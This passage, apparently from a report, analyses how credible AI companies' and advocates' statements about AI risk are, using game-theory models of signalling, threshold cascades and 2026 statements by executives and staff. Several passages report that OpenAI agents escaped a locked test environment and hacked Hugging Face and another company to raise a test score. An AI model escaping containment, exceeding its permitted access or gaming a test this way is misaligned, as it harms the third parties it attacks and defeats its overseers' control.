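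Another reason hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder is that a developer can race secretly for some time before its rival notices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay. In the model, if the risk of catastrophe is low enough, the two sides can't sustain restraint, however short the delay. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay. In between, they can do so only if cheating is detected within a certain time. But both sides racing is also an equilibrium in every case, so fear of catastrophe can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

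*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. It also predicts that, without such a change, the disaster would speed up the race if the rivals held certain beliefs.

### What makes a signal hard to fake

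*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how AI developers could show that their work benefits society. In the paper, a signal is anything observable that others can use to form beliefs about a developer, including what the developer leaves unsaid. Its meaning depends on how well it tracks actual behaviour. If careful and careless companies publish the same ethical principles, the principles don't help anyone tell them apart.

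The employees who write a company's principles may be sincere, but their sincerity is a poor guide to what the company will do if its incentives favor acting differently. For the same reason, an employee's honest warning is weak evidence of the company's own view.

Rosenstock compares signals that are hard to fake with ones that are easy to fake. Thomson's gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which a slow gazelle would find difficult. Poisonous frogs have bright colours, which harmless frogs can imitate. Making a fakeable signal harder to send can make it more reliable, as long as honest senders can still send it.

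The sacrifice must therefore be large enough to deter bluffers but small enough that honest speakers will still make it. Suppose a laboratory can back its warning by delaying its own launch, which would lose it 4 units of value. If it fears the danger, it gains 6 from being believed. If it is bluffing, it gains only 3, from slowing its rival. Only a laboratory that fears the danger would then delay. But if slowing the rival were worth 5, a bluffer would delay too, and the delay would not show that the warning was sincere. A researcher's resignation is believable for a similar reason, because people who don't share the fear would usually rather keep the salary.

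Rosenstock also describes earlier work in which players who have let a partner down can apologise. Cooperation can evolve if apologies lower the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, but the players must meet repeatedly, and some must be willing to accept apologies at the start. AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, but they have less reason to protect their reputations if they expect one of them to win the race for good.

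Rosenstock gives several reasons why deception can persist, even though false signals should eventually lose their meaning if listeners learn from experience. When deception is rare, people blame the liar and go on trusting the signal, just as a shopper sold an underweight bag of rice still trusts kilograms. Vague terms are easier to stretch than precise ones, which is a problem for words like "safe" and "serious risk". Developers also know far more than their listeners, and can pass claims through universities or governments that people trust more. They can mislead with true statements too, by dwelling on reasons for doubt and barely mentioning reasons for belief.

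Rewarding a good signal can also make it unreliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If regulators gave faster approval to companies that published frank warnings, companies would publish more warnings, but some of them would only sound frank. Rosenstock recommends using a variety of methods and designing demands so that behaving well is in companies' own interests.

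### Four ways to pay for credibility

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the United States may gain overwhelming power through AI. An adversary that expects this might attack first unless the US can show that it wouldn't use its power to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that says it is too worried about AI to exploit a lead faces much the same problem, because a government that intends to exploit its lead would make the same claim.

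Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of cheap talk. They think these are still worth something, because consistent statements over time can shift an adversary's beliefs a little, but that a government needs costlier signals when so much is at stake. They distinguish four kinds of cost:

| Cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
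| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets held in escrow |

Sunk costs can't show that a government is restrained here, because an aggressive one has more to gain from peace. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and dominating the adversary would be worth 50 to an aggressive US and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained US would pay up to 10 to avoid war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would. Instalment costs have the same flaw.

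The $10 million that Musk donated to keep AI beneficial was also a sunk cost. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* says that he gave it two years before critics called his warnings tactical, and concludes that their accusation fails. The date shows that the gift wasn't a reply to those critics. But a rich person who saw little danger and wanted influence over AI might have given the same amount.

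Tying hands works in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of dominance, which is 50 here. Real penalties are rarely that large. Voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Penalties are often small even in ordinary politics. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the White House accord on AI commits the companies that signed it to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties.

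Reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The US could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the US broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. But the US might be able to take them back by force, and AI could make it so rich that it no longer cared about losing them. A loss that seems large today may be trivial to a state with powerful AI, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which leaders and their aims change, so a minister's sincere fear in 2026 is weak evidence of what his successor will want.

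These difficulties are greatest if the adversary is sure that the US will gain such power and abuse it. If it is unsure, a much weaker signal can be enough. In the same example, suppose the adversary would lose 40 by being dominated and 10 by going to war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 25%, so a signal that lowered its estimate from 30% to 20% would prevent the war.

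Some measures meant to reassure could also create an attention hazard. Patell and Guest propose more oversight of Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive projects. They warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons in these programmes might signal that such weapons are on the way.

### Flerov and the missing papers

During the Second World War, physicists' silence revealed a secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything. In early 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the research had become secret because their governments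 were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

American physicists had begun withholding papers on fission to keep useful results from Germany. Their silence was informative because they had published so much on the subject in 1939. If Flerov had started with a 20% probability of a secret bomb project, and thought such silence 90% likely with a project and 5% likely without one, he should have raised his estimate to 82%. But many physicists had moved to other military work during the war, which could also explain the silence. If that made the silence 30% likely without a bomb project, he should have raised his estimate only to about 43%.

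His letter was probably not decisive. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British bomb research since 1941, and Stalin's government approved a small uranium programme in September 1942. But Flerov had reached the right conclusion from journals that anyone could read. An AI laboratory that has never published its safety tests reveals little by withholding the next set, but if another laboratory has published them for every previous model, its rivals will notice when it stops.

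## Comparing what AI companies and their staff say in public and in private

Someone who hides concern about AI should sound more worried in private than in public, and someone who exaggerates it should sound less worried in private. Researchers can look for either gap by comparing what one person tells different audiences, if the statements were made at about the same time and cover the same risk over the same period. Few statements match this closely, because private remarks usually become known only when somebody chooses to repeat them.

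### How comparisons go wrong

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made two statements about AI in the late summer of 2026 that seem to conflict but are compatible. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted his August advice that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control with his September claim that AI had no chance of ending the world by 2030. But he repeated the August advice at a conference on 14 September, within a week of making the 0% claim, according to *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. A person can think that a laboratory should stop if it loses control of its work and also think that the world will survive until 2030.

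In July 2026, however, people in AI had a good reason to change their beliefs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had then hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

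Selective leaks can make it seem that people say different things in private and in public when they don't. Suppose an executive voices fear in one in ten private conversations and one in ten speeches. A worried colleague who has heard him in 50 conversations leaves the company and repeats the 5 frightening ones. Readers compare these with a mostly calm public record and conclude that he hides his fear. A calm colleague could give the opposite impression by repeating some of the other 45.

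In 2024 Gladstone AI, a small firm that the US State Department had hired to study the risks, made an early attempt to collect private views more systematically. Its report drew on private conversations with staff at leading laboratories. Some of them estimated the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" that year, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but even the highest estimate implied that one was unlikely, so its absence is little evidence of whether the answers were accurate or sincere. Gladstone didn't name the people, so nobody could compare their answers with what they had said in public. By 2026 some laboratory staff were publishing estimates under their own names, and the Gladstone interviews are now mainly of historical interest.

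### Reasons to sound calmer

AI companies have several reasons to understate danger besides the fear of putting off customers. Investors may worry that governments will restrict a product that sounds unsafe. Some engineers won't want to work on something that could kill their families. If a product causes harm, a plaintiff could cite the company's earlier warnings as evidence that it knew of the danger.

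*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, makes the best-known case for suspecting this kind of concealment. Baum's main comparison is with cigarette companies, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer and so helped to delay regulation. He argued that AI companies could promote doubt about superintelligence for the same reason. They would probably find it easier, because smoking had already killed a great many people, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet and has harmed no one. But Baum thought that most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest. His paper shows that AI companies have a motive and a method for spreading doubt, but leaves open whether any of them has done so.

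Huang has such a motive. Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. He also has political reasons to sound calm. At the September conference, he took a call from Donald Trump and put it on loudspeaker for an audience of hundreds. When Trump objected to slowing AI down, Huang told him he was right. Few chief executives would have contradicted a president in that setting, whatever they believed.

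There is also some evidence that Huang means what he says. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* that Huang challenged Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about his warnings, so he seems to have taken much the same line at the White House as on television. But Trump has contempt for such warnings, so Huang was unlikely to admit to being afraid there even if he was.

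### Reasons to sound more alarmed

Warnings can benefit a company in ways other than making its product sound powerful. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) examined what the two companies had to gain from their warnings and pointed to their expected stock market listings and the US midterm elections. Experts told the agency that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

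Safety rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. An audit that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. A large company might therefore exaggerate the danger to get rules it can afford and smaller competitors can't.

Talk of extinction may also distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had again turned to existential risk and away from risks that exist today. Her example was military AI, which people already use to kill. Her criticism applies even to sincere warnings, which can be just as distracting as insincere ones.

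Huang suspects a legal motive. He told CBS that the companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", as *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* took him to mean that some of them wanted protection from liability for harm caused by their products. This accusation is easier to test than most claims about motives, because people can read what the companies propose.

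Some Republican legislators were equally suspicious. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reported growing doubt among them about industry leaders' motives for issuing such urgent warnings. In Raw Story's summary (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026), they saw the warnings as a "blatant money grab".

Recruitment can reward both hiding and exaggerating concern about AI risk. Some engineers avoid companies that sound dangerous, but others look for companies that take danger seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that many of the company's recruits had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking them to tell the companies they had turned down which practice it was. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing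 the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite such practices just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about. In that case, job interviews would encourage people to exaggerate their concern.

The usual reply to the charge of hype is that the warnings came before the motives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. A share sale in 2026 can't explain those earlier warnings, though it could explain why a company repeats them more loudly now. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company gives up more by pausing training than by making a speech, but OpenAI's agents had just attacked other companies, so it might have had to pause anyway.

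A company can also conceal and exaggerate in the same statement. It benefits most if people believe that its current product is safe and that its next one will be extraordinarily powerful. Researchers should therefore check whether it understates the risks of models it already sells and overstates the power of future ones.

### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

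In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi thinks this mild wording attracted more signatures. People could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary, and the letter didn't spell out the threat to human existence. A signature therefore shows only that someone is at least somewhat worried.

Some signatories added comments, which show differences in their views that a count of signatures would miss. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

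The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on launch day, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared slightly later counts with the number of employees on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Anthropic staff who didn't sign may still have been concerned, since some may not have seen the letter before it came out and others may have thought it too weak.

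Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. At Anthropic, the chief executive signed and the company endorsed the letter, so employees risked little by signing and may even have felt some pressure to. Meta's chief scientist signed too, but the company declined to comment to CNN about the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). A junior employee at Meta therefore had less reason to expect approval. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names. If a larger share of signatories did so at Meta than at Anthropic, that would suggest fear of the employer mattered.

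Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind didn't sign. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* attributed this to political calculation, because he had earlier shown some sympathy for a slowdown. That is a guess, but it fits his other statements. He had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and in September he praised Amodei's plan for pacing AI. His missing signature probably didn't mean that he was unconcerned.

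### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, claimed that executives soften their words for the press but express fear in private. This is the most direct allegation of concealment in the 2026 evidence, but it is hard to check because he didn't name the executives or say when they spoke or what probability they gave.

His resignation is better evidence of his own belief. According to Mint, Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees must stay for six before their shares vest. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some shares and still published his warning. He also pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the suspicion that his warning was an advertisement. Still, his posts drew more than 125 million views, and some people would give up a lot of money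 for that much attention.

Coxon's sacrifice can't show that he judged his colleagues correctly, however sincere he is. A worried person may notice other people's worried remarks more than their calm ones, and colleagues may say more about their fears to someone who shares them. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" at Anthropic. But staff could use such language out of fear or out of excitement about doing work that mattered.

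Some of what Coxon said weakened his own case, which makes him more credible. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. If he is right, some of the people at OpenAI who seemed unworried were not hiding concern.

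Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety methods, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

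Hubinger's reply is in some ways more useful than Coxon's posts. He gave a number and a time period, and he still worked for the company, so he had something to lose. But he confirmed only that people at Anthropic hold this belief. The parts of his reply that Hindustan Times quotes don't address whether executives tone it down for the press. His "we" could also mean either most of the staff or a few researchers who already specialise in AI risk. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon, a small number at a company with thousands of staff.

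Anthropic's leaders hadn't kept their concern secret. In January, Amodei had published a warning of about 20,000 words on AI's imminent risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). If Amodei was hiding anything, it was how worried he was. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised the essay on roughly those grounds, saying that Amodei conceded AI might kill everyone but discouraged people from saying so too plainly or calling for anything too costly. Amodei may have been softening his message for the press, or he may sincerely believe that alarming language does harm.

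Coxon's posts drew a response that Amodei's essay hadn't, including calls for new rules from members of both parties in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. People may have reacted differently more because the posts were short and blunt and the essay was long than because Anthropic had hidden anything.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

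Later that month, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

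Amodei's account of his own beliefs is fairly easy to compare with his record. He says he had long thought the risks serious but saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. So by 2026 he had changed his mind about whether companies should slow down, while his view of how dangerous AI is had stayed roughly the same. A researcher who treated these as one question might wrongly conclude that he had been hiding his fear in 2023.

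Amodei's proposal has three steps, and Anthropic would give up more for some than for others. First, the company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and then governments would, including authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes the offer more practical but weaker evidence of concern. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes the frontier as dominated by two American companies. If every company slowed down equally, those two would keep their lead, so they might support the plan even if they weren't afraid of AI.

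The essay is also a partial test of Huang's accusation. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, which may refer to competition law's limits on what rival companies can agree to. So he does want help with a legal obstacle, but permission to agree on a slower pace is different from protection against lawsuits over harm.

The public replies committed people to very little, except for the one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which committed his company to nothing. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he loved the proposal, but by then he worked for Anthropic. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. His reply is the most informative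 because people can check whether he keeps that promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

An Amazon spokesperson rejected the idea that the industry had to choose between progress and safety, and Huang said that the people predicting doom must have "ulterior reasons". Amazon and Nvidia had their own commercial interests in fast progress, so a reader who discounts Amodei's warning because of Anthropic's interests should discount these reassurances too.

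### Altman's record from 2015 to 2026

Altman has talked publicly about AI risk for longer than most executives, so his record is useful for seeing how much one speaker's statements can vary.

| Date | Setting | What Altman said or signed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | His blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| May 2023 | Senate hearing | His worst fear is that the industry will do significant harm to the world, and the government should license powerful models |
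| May 2023 | Statement by the Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing | Requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous" |
| June 2025 | His blog post "The Gentle Singularity" | The takeoff has started and the future looks good, but people must solve the alignment problem |
| July 2026 | Podcast | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
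| September 2026 | Reply to Amodei | The industry needs to pace the frontier |

Altman's bluntest statement came about ten months before OpenAI was announced. At the time he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had no AI model to advertise. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to sell his products, though if he already hoped to start an AI laboratory, he might have benefited from making AI sound important.

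The first hearing in the table shows how much an answer can depend on the question. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's sentence from 2015 back to him, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He spoke of significant harm to the world only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman's worst fear wasn't unemployment and that he still hadn't said what it was. Two weeks later Altman signed the statement about extinction.

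This is probably the best evidence in his record that he softened his words for an audience, because the statements are so close together and no obvious news came between them. He spoke to the senators about harm in general terms, but he was willing to mention extinction in a statement that hundreds of others had signed. Still, he may have been following the senator's lead, and he never denied that AI could cause extinction.

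Between 2023 and 2025 Altman went from asking for licences to warning against compulsory approval. Both statements were about regulation, and we can't tell from his public statements why his position changed. Critics could conclude that his earlier fear was false or that he was now hiding it, but he might have lost faith in licensing while thinking the danger was just as great, or adapted to a new administration that disliked licensing.

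In July 2026 he gave the Hugging Face attack as his reason for sounding more worried. According to Axios, he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. It sounds as if his feelings about the risk had caught up with what he had been saying since 2015. But OpenAI had also just hacked two other companies, and sounding shaken was a sensible public response.

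### Ten colleagues and one threshold

The warnings of 2026 may have spread because people became more willing to speak, as in Kuran's theory of preference falsification. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how groups whose members have almost identical preferences can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they will.

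Suppose ten people at an AI company are all worried, but each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

If the lowest threshold rises from 0 to 1, nobody speaks, because everyone is waiting for at least one other person to speak first. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten people are as worried as before, but an observer who counts public warnings will find none instead of ten.

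| Thresholds of the ten staff | How many speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, after a former colleague speaks | 10 |

In the third group, three people speak and the rest stay silent, because each of them is waiting for at least four people to speak. In the last, one outsider speaking is enough to get everyone in the previously silent group to speak. Coxon may have played this role in September, when he resigned and Hubinger soon backed him in public.

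### Cascade or new evidence?

The other explanation is that events in 2026 made people more worried. If so, their private views should also have changed, and people who already spoke freely should have become more alarmed. In a pure cascade, private views would stay the same and people would speak up only after seeing others do so.

Timing alone can't show which explanation is right. The July letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so new evidence may have changed people's minds. But the attack also gave people who were already worried a respectable reason to say so. If that lowered one person's threshold from 1 to 0 in the silent group of ten, all ten would speak even though nobody's belief had changed.

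The signature counts are more informative. The letter had 1,134 signatories on launch day and, according to Willison, 1,324 by early August. So about 86% of them signed on the first day, and most of those probably signed before the list was public, which means they can't have been responding to the published names. An open letter helps people get past their thresholds for speaking out, because nobody has to be the first to do so in public. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate.

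A cascade could still have happened in private, if people signed after hearing which colleagues already had. To check this, a researcher would need to know when each person signed and whose names they had seen by then. It would also help to know how many signed before 21 July. The letter doesn't mention the attack. Its stated reason for the request is the automation of AI research, a concern Anthropic had written about in June.

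Amodei's change is harder to explain as a cascade. He had been warning about AI for years, so he didn't need others to speak first before he would call it dangerous, and he named the developments that had changed his mind. But calling for a slowdown was a bigger step than warning about risk, and by September over 1,000 people in the industry had asked for the means to carry one out. Alberto expected Amodei's worries to be well received partly because others had "paved the way".

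New evidence therefore seems to better explain what leaders proposed, while a cascade seems a more plausible explanation for how bluntly some staff spoke in September. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July letter under their own names, so neither had been completely silent. Six weeks later they were talking about human extinction. Hubinger's reply seems to describe what he and his colleagues already believed, and he published it only after Coxon had spoken first.

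## Why advocates and safety researchers soften their message

Some people who want governments to take AI risk seriously understate their own concern about it. They have no product to sell, and most of them would like the public to be as worried as they are, but they think a milder message will achieve more.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture describe an argument they kept hearing from safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people said it would be great if progress towards AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) stopped, but that this isn't feasible, so it is more sensible to push for something that could pass. They reasoned that voicing an extreme belief or a hopeless proposal makes people take the speaker less seriously on feasible proposals too, so speakers should be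 tactical in what they say while avoiding outright lies.

### What candour might cost

The evidence that candour damages credibility is mostly anecdotal. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a dialogue between two members of the AI safety community who post as habryka and OliviaJ. OliviaJ says she used to complain about softened messages, much as Leahy and Alfour do, but became more sympathetic after moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after he raised the risk of extinction. Staffers had also told her that the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence.

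Her other, more practical reason is that it takes a long time to explain how AI might take over, and longer to connect that to a particular policy. In a short meeting she was tempted to mention extinction briefly and then talk about terrorists and cyberattacks, which she also considered real dangers.

Advocates may also keep quiet because of the attention hazard, since publicity might start a race by leading governments to speed up AI development. OliviaJ leaned towards approving of silence for that reason, but she disliked it when people told others to avoid the media in case they made the cause look foolish.

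Whether softening the message helps can depend on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a modest safety law is worth 1 and a strong one is worth 20. An adviser who talks only about terrorists has a 30% chance of getting the modest law, so the expected value of her approach is 0.3. If she says that AI may kill everyone, her chance of getting the modest law falls to 20%, but she gains a 1% chance of getting the strong one, which raises the expected value to 0.4. If the chance of the strong law were 0.2% instead, the expected value of bluntness would be only 0.24. I doubt any adviser can tell 1% from 0.2%.

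The essay *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* makes a similar objection to softening. The Overton window is the range of views people can express in politics without seeming extreme. Someone who shades the truth to manage it is predicting how a complex system will react, and the essay argues that he should have to defend that prediction like any other of its kind. The same goes for someone who speaks bluntly to shift the window.

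### Is it lying, and who is doing it?

Leahy and Alfour think softening is wrong as well as unwise. They argue that hiding a belief is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the motive. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company promises to put certain safeguards in place before it develops more dangerous models. They thought many safety researchers were praising RSPs in public while privately believing that all AGI progress should already have stopped. When Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, people told them most of the field disagreed.

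They also claimed that many heads of AI companies would say in private that a saner world would stop, but kept quiet to avoid falling behind their competitors. Like Coxon three years later, they didn't name the people who had said this.

Some readers objected to the word "lying". One replied to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum that people don't usually call an omission a lie, even if it is misleading. The reader's example was someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass, which is honest unless he misrepresents his preference elsewhere. Alfour was disappointed by the objection about omissions and answered it in *On lies and liars*. For measuring concern, it doesn't matter much whether deliberate silence counts as lying, because it conceals concern either way.

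A more serious objection is that the people accused may not have held the view they were supposedly hiding. Leahy and Alfour had called Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose organisation had promoted RSPs, "the loudest silence". He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and so would need clearer evidence of danger.

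Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 35%, but he thought RSPs could bring it below 5% if companies implemented them well and a regulator required them. He also thought that a halt to training larger models might do little good, while a halt to making better chips could do a lot but would be extremely hard to arrange. Someone with these views could sincerely campaign for RSPs and still be very frightened of AI.

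Others didn't know what to ask for. Seth Herd, another commenter, said most of the serious safety people he heard from thought everyone should stop but that this was impossible, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. Their vague public positions could honestly reflect mixed beliefs. Max H, who favoured an immediate stop, thought that few people were hiding anything and that even very bright researchers were often confused.

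Leahy and Alfour had spoken to many people in private, so they may well have been right about some of them, but their post doesn't give enough detail to tell how many. habryka thought he had seen one public case, at a Senate hearing in 2023. Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, said "I don't know", then recommended safety tests and closer tracking of computing power. habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Another reader thought Matheny was answering a question about timing, on which he could honestly have been unsure.

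### SB 1047

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people should say plainly what they believe about AI risk, even if they work in policy. By courage he means naming what they think is the real problem, and he says they can do this while being polite and admitting that the listener may disagree.

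Soares's main dispute is with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, since the bill was already slightly too controversial and a milder version might have survived.

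Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He pointed to Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the US behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect large technology companies from new competitors. Soares took their remarks to mean that politicians thought the bill was about an ordinary industry. He also thought a request for annual reports seemed suspicious coming from people who feared that everyone would die.

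Soares concedes that the bill's fate didn't show which of the two views was right. His friend thinks a milder bill would have passed, and Soares thinks a blunter one would have done better, but nobody introduced either bill. Under both theories, the actual bill could fail. If someone thought a veto was 60% likely under either theory, the veto shouldn't change their opinion of the theories.

The remarks by Cruz and Vance are weak evidence too. Neither had a vote on a Californian bill, and a politician who dislikes regulation might cite China no matter how supporters of regulation argue for it. Vance said he didn't know whether the US could pause if AI got out of control, because China might not. Soares reports that some of his own friends took this as a bad sign, but he took it as a good one because he thought Vance was engaging with the real problem. If supporters of bluntness can count both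 sympathy and resistance as progress, it is hard to see what would change their minds.

Soares offers the response to his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one said he had no time. The friend admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and some officials praised the book only in private. Endorsing a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. The friend still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been blunter, since an approach that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

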